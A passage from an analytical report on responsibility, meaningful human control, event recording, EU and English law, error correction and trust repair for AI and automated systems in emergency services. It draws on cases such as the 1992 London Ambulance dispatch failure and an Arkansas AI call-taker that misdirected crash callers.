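Elish's case studies show how this can happen, but not how often. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental support. Participants judged hypothetical crashes and blamed the machine less than the human driver when both had made an error. The public might judge an experienced fire commander differently, but a commander still has good reason to worry about being blamed for a system's mistakes.

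The person closest to a failure can still be to blame for it. If the commander's training had covered how metal affects thermal images, and the operator had pointed out the partition, the commander should have waited. If the tablet showed only a green "clear" and the service's procedure required a decision within 30 seconds, others bear most of the blame. An inquiry therefore has to establish what the commander knew, how much time they had and whether they could have refused to rely on the drone.

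Fear of blame can also distort trust. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious. A commander who would have to justify overruling the drone could see following it as the cautious choice. The assessors of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software foresaw a similar problem for dispatchers who ignore a correct alert. A service can reduce this pressure by reviewing some decisions to follow the software, including some that turned out well, as closely as it reviews decisions to overrule it.

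### Whether the commander had meaningful control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for the kind of control that makes people responsible for a system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires someone who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and of their own role.

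The drone fails the tracking condition if its software reports "clear" whenever it detects no fire. A commander has a strong reason not to send a crew into an area that the camera could not examine. A drone that responded to this reason would report the area behind the partition as unknown.

The tracing condition also fails if the relevant knowledge is divided between people. The engineers may know that metal blocks the camera's view but not that the fire service uses the drone to decide when crews can enter. The commander knows about this use but not about the camera's limit. An "approve entry" button would give the commander formal authority but not the missing knowledge.

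Verhagen reports an objection to using tracking to assign responsibility. A hidden fire is a reason for anyone not to enter the building, so knowing that the system should have responded to it does not identify who is responsible. On this view, only tracing can do that. Tracking still helps designers identify what the drone should have reported.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to measure such control. For *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) held an online discussion with five experts. Most of them found an existing method, the cascade approach, useful for measuring traceability to a person. In this method, several aspects of a person's control are scored on a six-point scale, and the lowest score limits the result. Verhagen illustrates it with two imaginary operators, one overloaded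 and one inexperienced.

| Aspect | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Human's operational control | 3 | 3 |
| Robot's operational control | 2 | 2 |
| Human's involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | 4 | 2 |
| Ability to interact with the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| Final score | 0 | 2 |

The method takes the higher of the two scores for operational control, which is 3 for both operators. The final score is the lowest of that number and the remaining scores. The overloaded operator scores lower overall, but improving their ability to interact from 0 to 3 would raise their final score to 3. The inexperienced operator would need to improve in three aspects to reach 3. This is why the experts wanted to see the separate scores and opposed setting a pass mark.

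The experts also warned against judging control by a single result. One said, "A system can be under meaningful human control and show very questionable outcomes." The search left a firefighter burned, but its outcome alone cannot show whether the commander had control. They agreed, however, that control is lacking when an operator misses a decision because of overload. These are the views of one small group, and one session cannot establish that the scores predict who would act well in a fire.

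Verhagen later measured control in the 72-person simulated firefighting experiment that also compared explanations. Participants worked with two robots. One left 71% of decisions to the human, and the other left 19%. Participants could take back any decision a robot had kept. Their average control score was 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference.

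The participants' behaviour is more revealing than these scores. An earlier survey had estimated how morally sensitive a decision must be before people become uncomfortable with a machine making it. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions above that level for itself, participants took back only 27% of them, and 53% noticed that the robots differed in how many decisions they kept. The participants came from the university and the researchers' contacts. They were not firefighters, and trained commanders might intervene more often. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat the right to override a machine as proof that people control it.

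### What an event recorder must store

An inquiry can judge the commander fairly only if it can reconstruct what happened. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka propose that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed and did, and relevant data about its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did.

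*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) separates who should be accountable from what evidence is needed to judge that. For the warehouse, a recorder would have to capture enough to answer at least the following questions.

| Question for the inquiry | What the recorder must store |
|---|---|
| What could the drone detect? | Original images and sensor readings, flight path, faults and areas it could not examine |
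| How did the software reach its result? | Software version, settings, intermediate results, confidence and the threshold for reporting "clear" |
| What did people see? | The contents of each screen and the time of each alert |
| What did people decide? | Orders, approvals and overrides, who made them, and the radio traffic |
| Is the record reliable? | Synchronised clocks, signs of gaps or tampering, and a copy stored outside the drone |

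A recorder that stores too little could make the moral crumple zone worse. Suppose it stores only "ground floor clear, 94% confidence" at 14:06 and "entry approved by commander" at 14:07. The commander's choice would be the only human decision in the record. The original images could show that the partition hid part of the room, and engineers could run the same software on them to see whether it repeats the error. Purchase and training records, which are not stored on the drone, could show why the commander did not expect the error.

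Even a small clock error can shift the blame. Suppose the tablet records a warning at 14:07:20 and the control room records the order to enter at 14:07:00. The warning seems to have come too late. But if the tablet's clock was 40 seconds fast, the warning appeared at 14:06:40, 20 seconds before the order, and the inquiry would need to ask whether the commander saw it.

The software's confidence cannot replace the original data. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a fictional emergency in which an AI agent assesses damage from drone images for several hours. Its results begin to diverge from those of human assessors, but its confidence stays high. Investigators use an audit trail to establish what the agent observed before anyone detected the problem and who approved each decision passed to a human.

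Groups of drones need more detailed records. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on teams of people and drone swarms, raises the question of who is accountable when a decision depends on opaque sensor fusion, the merging of data from several sensors. If five drones contribute to one map of the warehouse, a recorder that stores only the finished map cannot show which drone missed the fire. It also needs to store each drone's readings before they are merged.

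Full records may contain images of injured people and the voices of firefighters under stress. To protect their privacy, a service can allow only investigators to see the records and set a date for deleting them, but it has to suspend deletion as soon as someone is hurt. It could write its requirements into a purchase contract using the levels of transparency that IEEE 7001 sets out for investigators.

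*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a municipal pilot of Climate RADAR, which uses a language model to turn flood and heatwave warnings into advice on what to do. Municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The system logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources, and Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

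That rating is weak evidence for the value of logging. Lim does not report a comparison with staff who used the same system without the log, so other features may explain the result. An almost identical figure, 4.41, appears as the trust rating of the 52 participants in a user study, so it is unclear whose opinions the number represents. Staff might also like a log because they expect it to protect them from blame. A better test would plant an error in the system and see whether investigators could find its cause from the log. Even then, the staff's question about who is responsible would remain, because a time and a model version do not determine that.

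### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns some of these recommendations into legal duties. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritize their dispatch, or to triage emergency patients. A classifier that ranks emergency medical calls would normally be high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk.

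The Act's wording is narrower than Lim's statement that it treats disaster management decision systems as high-risk. A system that advises residents to leave a flooded area does not automatically qualify as high-risk, and neither does the warehouse drone, which searches a building after the dispatcher has sent the crews. Other parts of the Act, or aviation and product law, may still apply to them.

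The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use it in their work. The provider of a high-risk system must design it to record relevant events automatically. People overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An ambulance service that deploys the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

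That last duty is directly relevant to the moral crumple zone. If a service names a dispatcher as overseer but provides no training and no time to question an alert, the service has failed in its own duty. The Act cannot guarantee that an inquiry will notice this failure, and a named overseer is easy to blame. Training records and staffing levels therefore matter to an inquiry as much as the alert itself.

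Both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an injury claim that begins a year later. Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems of this kind must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. For a dispatch system, the assessment could examine whether callers with certain accents are more likely to end up in the low-priority queue.

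These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to the listed uses, including emergency calls and dispatch, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as some medical devices. Until then, a service that wants reliable logs and trained overseers has to require them in its contracts and procedures.

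### Recourse for people harmed

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a person significantly harmed by a decision will have a right to an explanation from the deployer of what role a listed high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. People can also complain to a supervisory authority if they think someone has broken the Act, but neither right provides compensation.

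An injured person may be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

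A mistake does not prove that a product was defective. If the manufacturer clearly warned that the drone could not see through metal, a court might find the drone as safe as people were entitled to expect. The firefighter would then need to bring a claim against the service, and that claim would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

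England takes a different approach. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so courts mostly apply general rules on negligence and human rights after someone has suffered harm. The outcome can depend on which emergency service made the mistake:

- **Ambulance services** can owe a duty to a particular patient once they accept a call. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held a service liable after an ambulance took about 40 minutes, without good reason, to reach a woman having an asthma attack.
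- **Fire services** have no general duty in negligence to answer a call, but can be liable if they make the danger worse. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), a fire officer had ordered a building's sprinklers turned off, and the fire spread.
- **Police forces** usually owe no such duty merely because someone calls for help. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), a woman called 999, but one force failed to pass on the full details to another, which gave the call a lower priority. Her former partner killed her before officers arrived. The Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim but allowed a claim based on the right to life to continue.

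Suppose the same faulty software gives two urgent calls a low priority. The family of a patient who dies waiting for an ambulance might win a negligence claim, while the family of someone killed waiting for the police probably could not. The EU's AI Act classes software that sets priorities for either service as high-risk. But the Act mainly regulates systems in advance, and families in EU countries still depend largely on national law when they sue an emergency service.

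The burned firefighter would have another legal claim in England, because employers must take reasonable care to provide a safe system of work. Relying on a drone that nobody had tested there when sending crews into buildings could breach that duty. If the commander was negligent, the fire service would normally have to pay for that mistake too. This protects the commander from most of the financial cost, but not from discipline or damage to their reputation.

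If someone dies, a coroner in England and Wales can investigate and question witnesses. The inquest cannot decide who is liable, but the coroner can send a report to an organisation that could prevent further deaths, and the organisation must reply within 56 days. A family could learn from an inquest how the software contributed to the death without first winning a lawsuit.

None of these routes helps people who do not know that software was involved. A caller whose father waited too long for an ambulance may blame the traffic or the dispatcher. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them. After a death or serious injury, a service has time to tell the family that software ranked the call and to give them the record of what the software did.

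## Repairability and the correction of errors

An inquiry may take months to establish why emergency software failed, and the same fault can harm other callers in the meantime. Repairability is how easily people can correct errors and keep them from recurring. The term is less settled than transparency, explainability, explicability or accountability. Engineers usually use it to mean how easily a technician can get a broken machine working again. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use "repair" more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They draw lessons for AI from disasters such as the Challenger explosion, and argue that safety takes continual management and repair by a whole organisation. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) studies how to repair a person's trust after a machine has let them down. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance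 Service* (1993) examines whether control-room staff could "intervene and correct the system" while calls were still coming in.

These uses concern different things: the operation under way, the system and organisation behind it, and the working relationship between people and the system. A dispatcher who redirects an ambulance from a wrong address has repaired the operation. The software will repeat the mistake unless someone also corrects its address file. If crews have stopped believing the addresses by then, the correction will not change their minds until they learn about it or see it work.

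### Correcting an error before it does harm

During an operation, a correction helps only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. Let D be the time from the error until someone notices it, C the time they need to decide what to do, A the time their action takes, and H the time from the error until the harm. The condition is

D + C + A < H.

Suppose a town has two streets called Mill Road, and dispatch software sends an ambulance to the wrong one. The patient has a severe allergic reaction and needs treatment within 15 minutes. The crew discover the mistake when they arrive after 9 minutes, the dispatcher takes 1 minute to assign another ambulance, and that ambulance takes 8 minutes to reach the patient. It arrives after 18 minutes, which is 3 minutes too late.

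Now suppose the software shows the dispatcher that there are two Mill Roads, and the dispatcher asks the caller which one is right. The answer reveals the error after 2 minutes, and the total falls to 11 minutes. To save as much time by driving faster, the second ambulance would have to cover an 8-minute journey in 1 minute.

A service rarely knows how soon a particular patient needs treatment. If one in five patients with a given reaction needs it within 10 minutes, a correction that takes 11 minutes comes too late for them. Some errors leave no time for correction. If a crew enters a burning building a minute after a drone reports it clear, they cannot rely on anyone correcting the report in time, so someone has to check it before ordering them in.

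Stopping the system must also leave people in a safe position. A search drone can return to its base when its operator interrupts it, but a program that coaches a bystander through CPR has to pass the caller to a person who knows what has already happened. Falling back to manual work requires enough staff who have practised the manual method and an up-to-date record of which patients are still waiting.

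The software's record may then differ from what people know. If the dispatcher redirects the ambulance by radio and nobody updates the computer, the software will still place it on the wrong Mill Road and may assign it to another patient there. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) lists three ways to improve teams of people and machines: maintaining and updating their "common ground", or shared understanding of the situation, monitoring the operator's condition, and dividing the work.

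### London's dispatch failure of 1992

In the early 1990s the London Ambulance Service covered about 6.8 million residents and received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Its control room used a paper-based system. A call-taker wrote the details on a form and looked up the location in a map book, and a conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague who chose an allocator for that part of London. The allocator picked an ambulance, and a dispatcher or radio operator passed on the instructions. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes, but staff had to track the vehicles and spot duplicate calls largely from memory and judgement.

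Managers were under heavy pressure to improve response times. They had abandoned one computer project in 1990 after it failed load tests, and they wanted its successor to choose an ambulance automatically for all but the most complex calls. No other British emergency service had gone that far. Most suppliers who asked about the contract worried about the 8 January 1992 deadline, but the service told them it was not negotiable.

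The software raised the same problem of reliance as today's AI, although it did not learn from data. It needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It also needed staff to trust it completely, because it would perform worse if they regularly second-guessed it. Such a system gives its users little room to correct its mistakes.

The service missed the January deadline and ran the system semi-manually for months. The computer took the calls and printed the details, while allocators kept paper records, corrected vehicle information and overrode poor suggestions.

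At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers switched to full automation. They had rearranged the control room, removed the paper backup and separated the allocators from the radio operators. Allocators now covered all of London instead of one division, and staff were to use only the ambulances the software proposed. Of the 1,513 problem reports users had filed during development, 81 were still open, including two about faults that the service itself had rated as severely degrading its work.

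The system worked while calls were few. As incidents increased, it lost track of more and more vehicles. Some crews pressed the wrong status button or none, some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to, and radio messages failed in areas with poor reception. The software sometimes sent several ambulances to one patient or failed to send the closest one.

It also produced exception messages when it could not resolve something and needed staff to deal with it. Unanswered messages generated further messages, the growing list slowed the computers, and older items scrolled off the top of the screen. Patients who were still waiting rang again, so new calls took longer to answer. Average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes that day.

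Some attempts to help made matters worse. Someone once cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Managers had also told crews to keep radio conversation to a minimum, so more data messages got through, but crews and controllers could no longer sort out wrong or duplicate assignments by talking.

The time condition explains why the room could not recover. The caller was often the first to know that an ambulance had gone astray, and might then wait ten minutes for someone to answer the phone. Errors therefore took longest to detect when they were most frequent. Staff had previously spotted mistakes on paper or by speaking to the radio operator beside them, but they could no longer do either.

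Managers suggested that the two days had been unusually busy, but on each day the service had carried fewer emergency patients than on an average October day. They also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found no direct evidence of this and thought it could have been at most one of many causes. Staff had come to expect the system to fail. The open fault reports justified their mistrust, and managers could have treated it as a reason to delay the launch.

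The inquiry team concluded that the design was at fault on those two days. The computer had not failed technically and had mostly done what its designers intended. Media outlets reported allegations that patients had died because of the delays. No coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death, though the delays may still have caused harm.

### Crashes, availability and rebuilding

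On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to the semi-manual method. The computer recorded and printed each call, and staff contacted the ambulance station nearest the incident, which had some freedom to choose the vehicle. The service also put more call-takers on each shift. This worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the system slowed and then froze. Staff restarted their workstations, as the supplier had taught them, but this did not help. They listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, and then returned entirely to paper, telephone and radio. Few calls were coming in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

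About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, until none remained. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up this fallback only for the paperless version of the system. Nobody had tested a server failure while the control room was using printers.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or way of working that people know to be safer. London's rollback on 27 October restored the old working method but kept the software, including faulty code that was already about two weeks old. Rolling back an AI model can similarly fail to remove a fault in the address data, the transfer rules or the speech transcription, because these may stay the same when the model changes.

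A fallback can also become too small as demand grows. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) puts the service's workload at 1.6 million calls a year, or about 4,400 a day. That is roughly twice the number in the early 1990s, so a paper system that could handle the calls of 1992 might not handle a busy night in 2017.

Engineers often summarise breakdowns and repairs as availability, the share of time for which a system is working:

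availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose a memory fault like London's stops a system after every 504 hours (three weeks) of operation, and engineers take 1 hour to restore it. Its availability is 504/505, or 99.8%. A system that runs for 5,040 hours and then stops for 10 has the same availability. However, the staff already on shift may manage on paper for an hour, while a ten-hour outage could require extra staff and help from neighbouring services.

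Availability also counts a system as working when it runs but gives wrong results. London's computers ran, though often slowly, for more than 30 hours between the launch on 26 October and the return to semi-manual work. The formula would count almost all of that time as available. The crash of 4 November would lower the score, though it did much less damage. Kroll and colleagues note more generally that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components and people interact.

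The inquiry team wanted the service to keep its plan for computerised dispatch but rebuild the system in stages over up to four years. It proposed that the service thoroughly check the existing software and retrain all control-room staff, then start with call-taking, address search and printed forms. Allocators would later receive reliable information about vehicles but still choose the ambulance themselves. The software would suggest ambulances only after that stage had worked. Call-takers could act on its suggestions only once everyone had full confidence in them, and only within limits, such as when the ambulance was less than ten minutes away.

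Each stage would let the service find faults while people still made the most important decisions. But working in stages also delayed the replacement of a slow and error-prone paper system. Repair also cost money. Hansard's *HC Deb 03 March 1994 vol 238 c856W* (1994) records that the health authority published a progress report that day and that the government was investing a further £14.8 million in the service in 1994–95.

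### Craighead County's crash callers

In 2026 an AI agent called Lezle answered non-emergency calls in Craighead County, Arkansas. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* cites a report by the local station K8 News that Lezle had taken nearly 5,000 calls in almost two months and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. Many of the calls were about records or warrants. Terra Summers, a dispatcher, described a saving of 70 hours of work as substantial.

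Summers also described an early error in which Lezle told some callers who reported car crashes to file an accident report online. The county's dispatchers send an officer to any car accident, so these callers should have received a police response. Taylor does not state how many callers got the wrong instruction, how long the error lasted or whether anyone was harmed.

The agent had safeguards. According to Summers, the words "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" send a caller straight to a human dispatcher. Jonesboro Right Now reported that dispatchers monitored the agent during a two-day trial and could take over any call. KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Lezle can also pass callers to other local government offices. But a caller who says "I've had an accident" uses none of the three words Summers mentioned, and dispatchers can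 take over only the calls they are following.

This error was harder to notice than a software crash because the agent answered, identified the subject and gave a clear instruction that would have suited some other callers. A driver with no reason to doubt it would hang up and look for the form. The error may also have been hard to see in the statistics, because a call that ends after the wrong instruction looks like one that needed no dispatcher.

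A service can make availability more informative by calculating it for each type of call and counting periods of wrong answers as downtime. Suppose an agent runs without interruption for 60 days but misdirects crash callers for 10 days before anyone notices, and correcting it takes another day. Its ordinary availability is 100%, but its availability for crash callers is 49/60, or about 82%.

Dispatchers in Craighead County report errors to senior administrators, who either fix them or refer them to the programmer. This gives errors a clear route to correction, but only once a dispatcher learns of them. Callers can help if the agent gives them a chance to speak up. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes an automated service in Arlington County that asks callers a question and transfers those who answer "no" to a person. It offers the others a link to an online form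 and sends it only if they agree. A crash caller who expected an officer could object when offered the link, though one who trusted the service might well accept it.

A repair can cause new errors. If the programmer made "accident" a trigger word, the agent would transfer crash callers to a dispatcher, but it would also transfer everyone who wanted a copy of an old accident report. The county would have to replay both kinds of call to the corrected agent. Police1 reports that Sparks, Nevada, similarly used the results of test calls to adjust its agent's transfer rules before launch.

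A few successful test calls prove little. If an agent still misdirects a share p of crash callers, the chance that n independent test calls reveal no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, the chance that 30 calls reveal no error is about 4%, so 30 faultless calls are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The county would need about 300 faultless calls to show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%. The test calls must also vary as real ones do. Three hundred recordings of staff saying "I want to report a car accident" would not show what the agent does when a caller says that someone has hit her.

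The last step is for Craighead County or its supplier to warn other agencies. Several American agencies have introduced similar agents, which may follow similar rules about online reports. Without a warning, the county's correction protects only its own callers.

### The work staff do to make AI fit

Much repair happens without a fault report. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nurses watched its output and telephoned emergency department doctors. To make the warnings useful, the nurses had to look up other information about the patient, judge when a doctor would have time to listen, and find a way to raise the matter without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgement. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because a new system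 disrupts routines and relationships and someone has to mend them. They found that the nurses' skill was essential to the program but easy to overlook.

Emergency call centres rely on similar work. FOX 9's *Anoka County AI* describes how dispatchers in Minnesota go through the transcripts of an agent named Eric to check the details. KOAA's *Colorado Springs Police Department launches AI system* reports that communications staff are to review their agent's performance regularly and update its answers as services change. London's allocators did the same kind of work before October 1992 whenever they overrode a poor suggestion.

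Finding and correcting an AI agent's errors takes time that the headline savings may leave out. Anoka County receives more than 1,000 calls a day, about two thirds of them not emergencies. If the agent handled 660 calls a day and each transcript took a minute to check, checking them all would take 11 hours of staff time a day. Checking only a sample would take less time, but rare errors would take longer to find. A service that reports how many hours its agent saves should subtract the hours that staff spend correcting it.

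Staff can also repair a system so well that their managers do not see how unreliable it is. London's semi-manual method worked because people compensated for the software, and full automation stopped them from doing so. Kroll and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger explosion, in which she found that people at NASA gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. A dispatcher who corrects the same wrong address every evening may likewise stop seeing it as an error. Logging each correction would help if it takes only a moment and managers use the log to fix the software rather than to judge the dispatcher. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their estimates of risk, which suggests that a service will do this work reliably only if it gives someone time for it.

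### Apologies, explanations and uncertainty

Kox ran a series of experiments, commissioned by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, in which people carried out simulated military missions with a robot or drone that failed them. In one experiment, 66 people, mostly students, played a game in which they had to return to base while short of ammunition. A robot controlled by a hidden experimenter advised them at three points. It first told them to take shelter, which was correct. It then reported no enemies and told them to go on, but an enemy appeared.

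The robot admitted to everyone that its advice had been wrong. It also told some participants that it was really sorry, explained to others that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, and did both for a third group. It then advised them to take shelter again.

Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale after the enemy appeared, then recovered to 4.44 after the robot's message and its third piece of advice. Only participants who heard both the regret and the explanation showed a clearly significant recovery. The result for regret alone was borderline, and an explanation without regret had no significant effect. Kox concludes that regret was crucial.

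The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The group that heard both messages had lost the most trust before the robot apologised, even though all groups had received the same treatment until then, so its members had more trust to regain. They still ended with less trust than the group that heard neither message. Each group also had only 14 to 18 people.

The apology also had no detectable effect on whether people said they would follow the robot's next advice. Their average willingness to follow its advice was 5.85 the first time and 4.43 the third, though the robot told them to take shelter both times.

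In another experiment, civilians and soldiers searched two abandoned buildings with a small drone, which failed to warn them of a hazard. Before this error, the drone had told some of them how certain it was, for example that an area was clear "with 80% certainty". Both civilians and soldiers trusted the drone more when it did this. Among civilians, these messages also reduced the loss of trust after the error, and an apology combining regret with an explanation helped trust recover. Kox did not find either of these two effects among soldiers, whose training and experience of danger are probably closer to those of emergency crews.

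The cause of a disappointment also matters. In a reconnaissance mission, a robot left the agreed route because a river had dried up and opened a faster one. Regular status updates and an explanation of the change prevented a loss of trust without increasing participants' reported workload. In another mission, a partner that was guiding the participant failed to warn of a hazard in time. It attributed the failure either to a poor sensor or to a deliberate decision to take the faster route because the rest of the team was waiting. Trust was harder to repair when it said the choice was deliberate. Unlike a poor sensor, which an engineer can replace, a disagreement about whose safety comes first has to be settled by someone with the authority to set the robot's priorities.

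All these tasks were games, and participants knew that a missed enemy or hazard could not hurt them. A service can use the results to choose which messages to test with its own staff, but the results do not show that an apology would work on a paramedic whose patient has just died.

### Why trust should follow the repair

Trust repair is often desirable because people may abandon a good system after one error. Kox describes trust repair mainly as a remedy for such under-trust, but notes that a fall in trust can also be a logical response to poor performance. Whether trust should recover therefore depends on whether it was too high or too low for what the system can do.

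Suppose a drone finds 70% of the people in smoke-filled rooms, and a firefighter expects it to find 90%. After it misses someone, she lowers her estimate to 70%, which is appropriate trust. The drone then apologises, and her estimate returns to 90%. The drone still finds 70%, so the apology has produced over-trust. In a room with ten people, she expects the drone to miss one, but it will miss three on average, so she may call off the search too early.

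If the error had lowered her estimate to 40%, she would have been right to regain some trust even with the same camera, but only up to 70%. She could learn that limit from the drone's results in smoke or from an explanation that identifies when it fails, but not from an expression of regret. The service could also fit a better camera to remove the cause of the error, or stop using the drone in smoke and let her trust it in clear air.

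Even a useful explanation of an error may not help people judge which later reports to doubt. In Kox's study, a robot told some participants that it had mistaken an enemy for an ally because of his weapon. This gave them reason to doubt later reports that no enemies were near, but not to ignore a warning that enemies were present. Yet participants became less willing to take shelter, and the explanation made no detectable difference. They seem to have lost trust in the robot as a whole, when it would have been better to doubt only its reports that no enemies were near.

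In its recommendations, the London inquiry team wanted staff to have "total, demonstrable, confidence" in the next system's reliability. Demonstrated reliability is a sound basis for trust, but total confidence would discourage the checks that reveal further faults. Staff can rely on a system in ordinary use and still keep the paper forms, the radio channel and the authority to overrule it.

In Craighead County, an apology from Lezle would not have helped crash callers. An apology from the sheriff or the police chief could mean more, because they can send an officer and have someone change the instructions. The dispatchers will have good reason to let the agent sort crash calls again once someone has replayed a varied set of crash calls to the corrected version and it has transferred every one.

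## Designing, testing and introducing a system

Craighead County corrected its call-answering agent only after the agent had misdirected callers. A service can catch more errors before launch if it writes down what a system must do, tests each requirement, and lets the system do more only as it passes those tests.

### What Rotterdam's fire crews worried about

*Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services* (Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, 2024) reports the views of 40 Dutch fire service employees on AIDA, an AI decision aid that the safety region around Rotterdam is developing. When the employees gave their views, the developers had not yet settled AIDA's functions. One module would find people in drone video and tell firefighters, ambulance staff and civilians apart. Another would use past incidents to predict which vehicles and equipment a fire needs. A new officer would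 monitor the output and pass the relevant parts to the dispatcher and the incident commander.

Most participants were dispatchers or incident commanders. In each of ten group sessions, the researchers explained what AI can and cannot do, then presented a scenario meant to expose conflicts between values. In one scenario, a drone films a large industrial fire while some employees are missing. In another, software recommends sending one vehicle to a burning building, although procedure calls for two. Participants listed good and bad effects on each role and discussed how to strengthen the good ones and reduce the bad ones. The researchers then linked these effects to values such as autonomy, identity, well-being, trust and accountability.

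Participants feared losing the ability to work without the system. One asked, "Are you still sharp at the moment the system does something crazy?" Another expected that software that marks people in a video would draw attention away from the rest of the picture. Dispatchers worried that the new officer would bypass them. Participants also expected to be blamed if they ignored correct information or if they followed advice to send too few vehicles. Some would feel uneasy about sending fewer vehicles even if the reasons made sense to them, so a better explanation might not reassure them.

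*Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders* (Mioch, 2025) shows how concern about dependence on AI becomes a set of design requirements. The service will train staff extensively to use the system, judge its advice and work without it. The system will explain its advice to suit the person's task and role.

These requirements are still too vague to test, because "extensively" is not a measure of what a trained dispatcher can do. A testable version might require each dispatcher, with AIDA switched off, to assign vehicles to ten simulated fires as quickly and accurately as they did before AIDA was introduced.

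The scenario strongly affects which values people mention. Privacy came up only in the first session, where four participants discussed software that would choose which staff to call in. Mioch's later article reports nine sessions and 36 employees, which matches the original figures without that session. No members of the public took part, and the researchers did not ask participants about effects on the public, so the results are weak evidence of what people being filmed would want.

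### Why requirements are hard to write

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulties of writing specifications for autonomous systems. A specification is a detailed description that developers build to and testers check against. Systems for emergencies are especially hard to specify because people and machines work together in situations that change quickly.

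A drone's developers have to make assumptions about people. They might assume that a firefighter will leave a door open for the drone, even though crews have learned to close doors to slow a fire. The drone's specification also has to cover social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural norms, which might include whether it should keep filming an injured person after a firefighter reaches them.

People usually fill gaps in an instruction with common sense, but designers cannot rely on software to do so. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that tried to generate a controller from this rule allowed for walls that moved and struck the robot, so it reported that no controller could satisfy the rule. Adding the assumption that walls stay still solved the problem, but that assumption could be false in a burning building.

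Requirements may also change after launch. Conventional engineering fixes them before a system is used, which does not suit software that continues to learn. Even if a drone remains safe, its behaviour may need to change because crews have lost trust in it. Abeywickrama and colleagues set out research problems but do not test solutions. A fire service can make requirements easier to manage by limiting each one to stated conditions and recording its assumptions, so that someone notices when those assumptions no longer hold.

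### Five requirements for a search drone

Suppose a fire brigade wants a drone to search burning buildings of up to three floors. It marks each room as "person found", "searched, nobody seen" or "not searched". The brigade might write these requirements:

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | If the drone cannot see part of a room, it marks the room "not searched" within 2 seconds. | Testers block its view with smoke, furniture and metal sheets. |
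| Explainability | With each reported person, the display shows the image and the signs that triggered the report. | Operators reject more false reports with these reasons than without them, and no more true ones. Testers remove each sign to check that it affected the report. |
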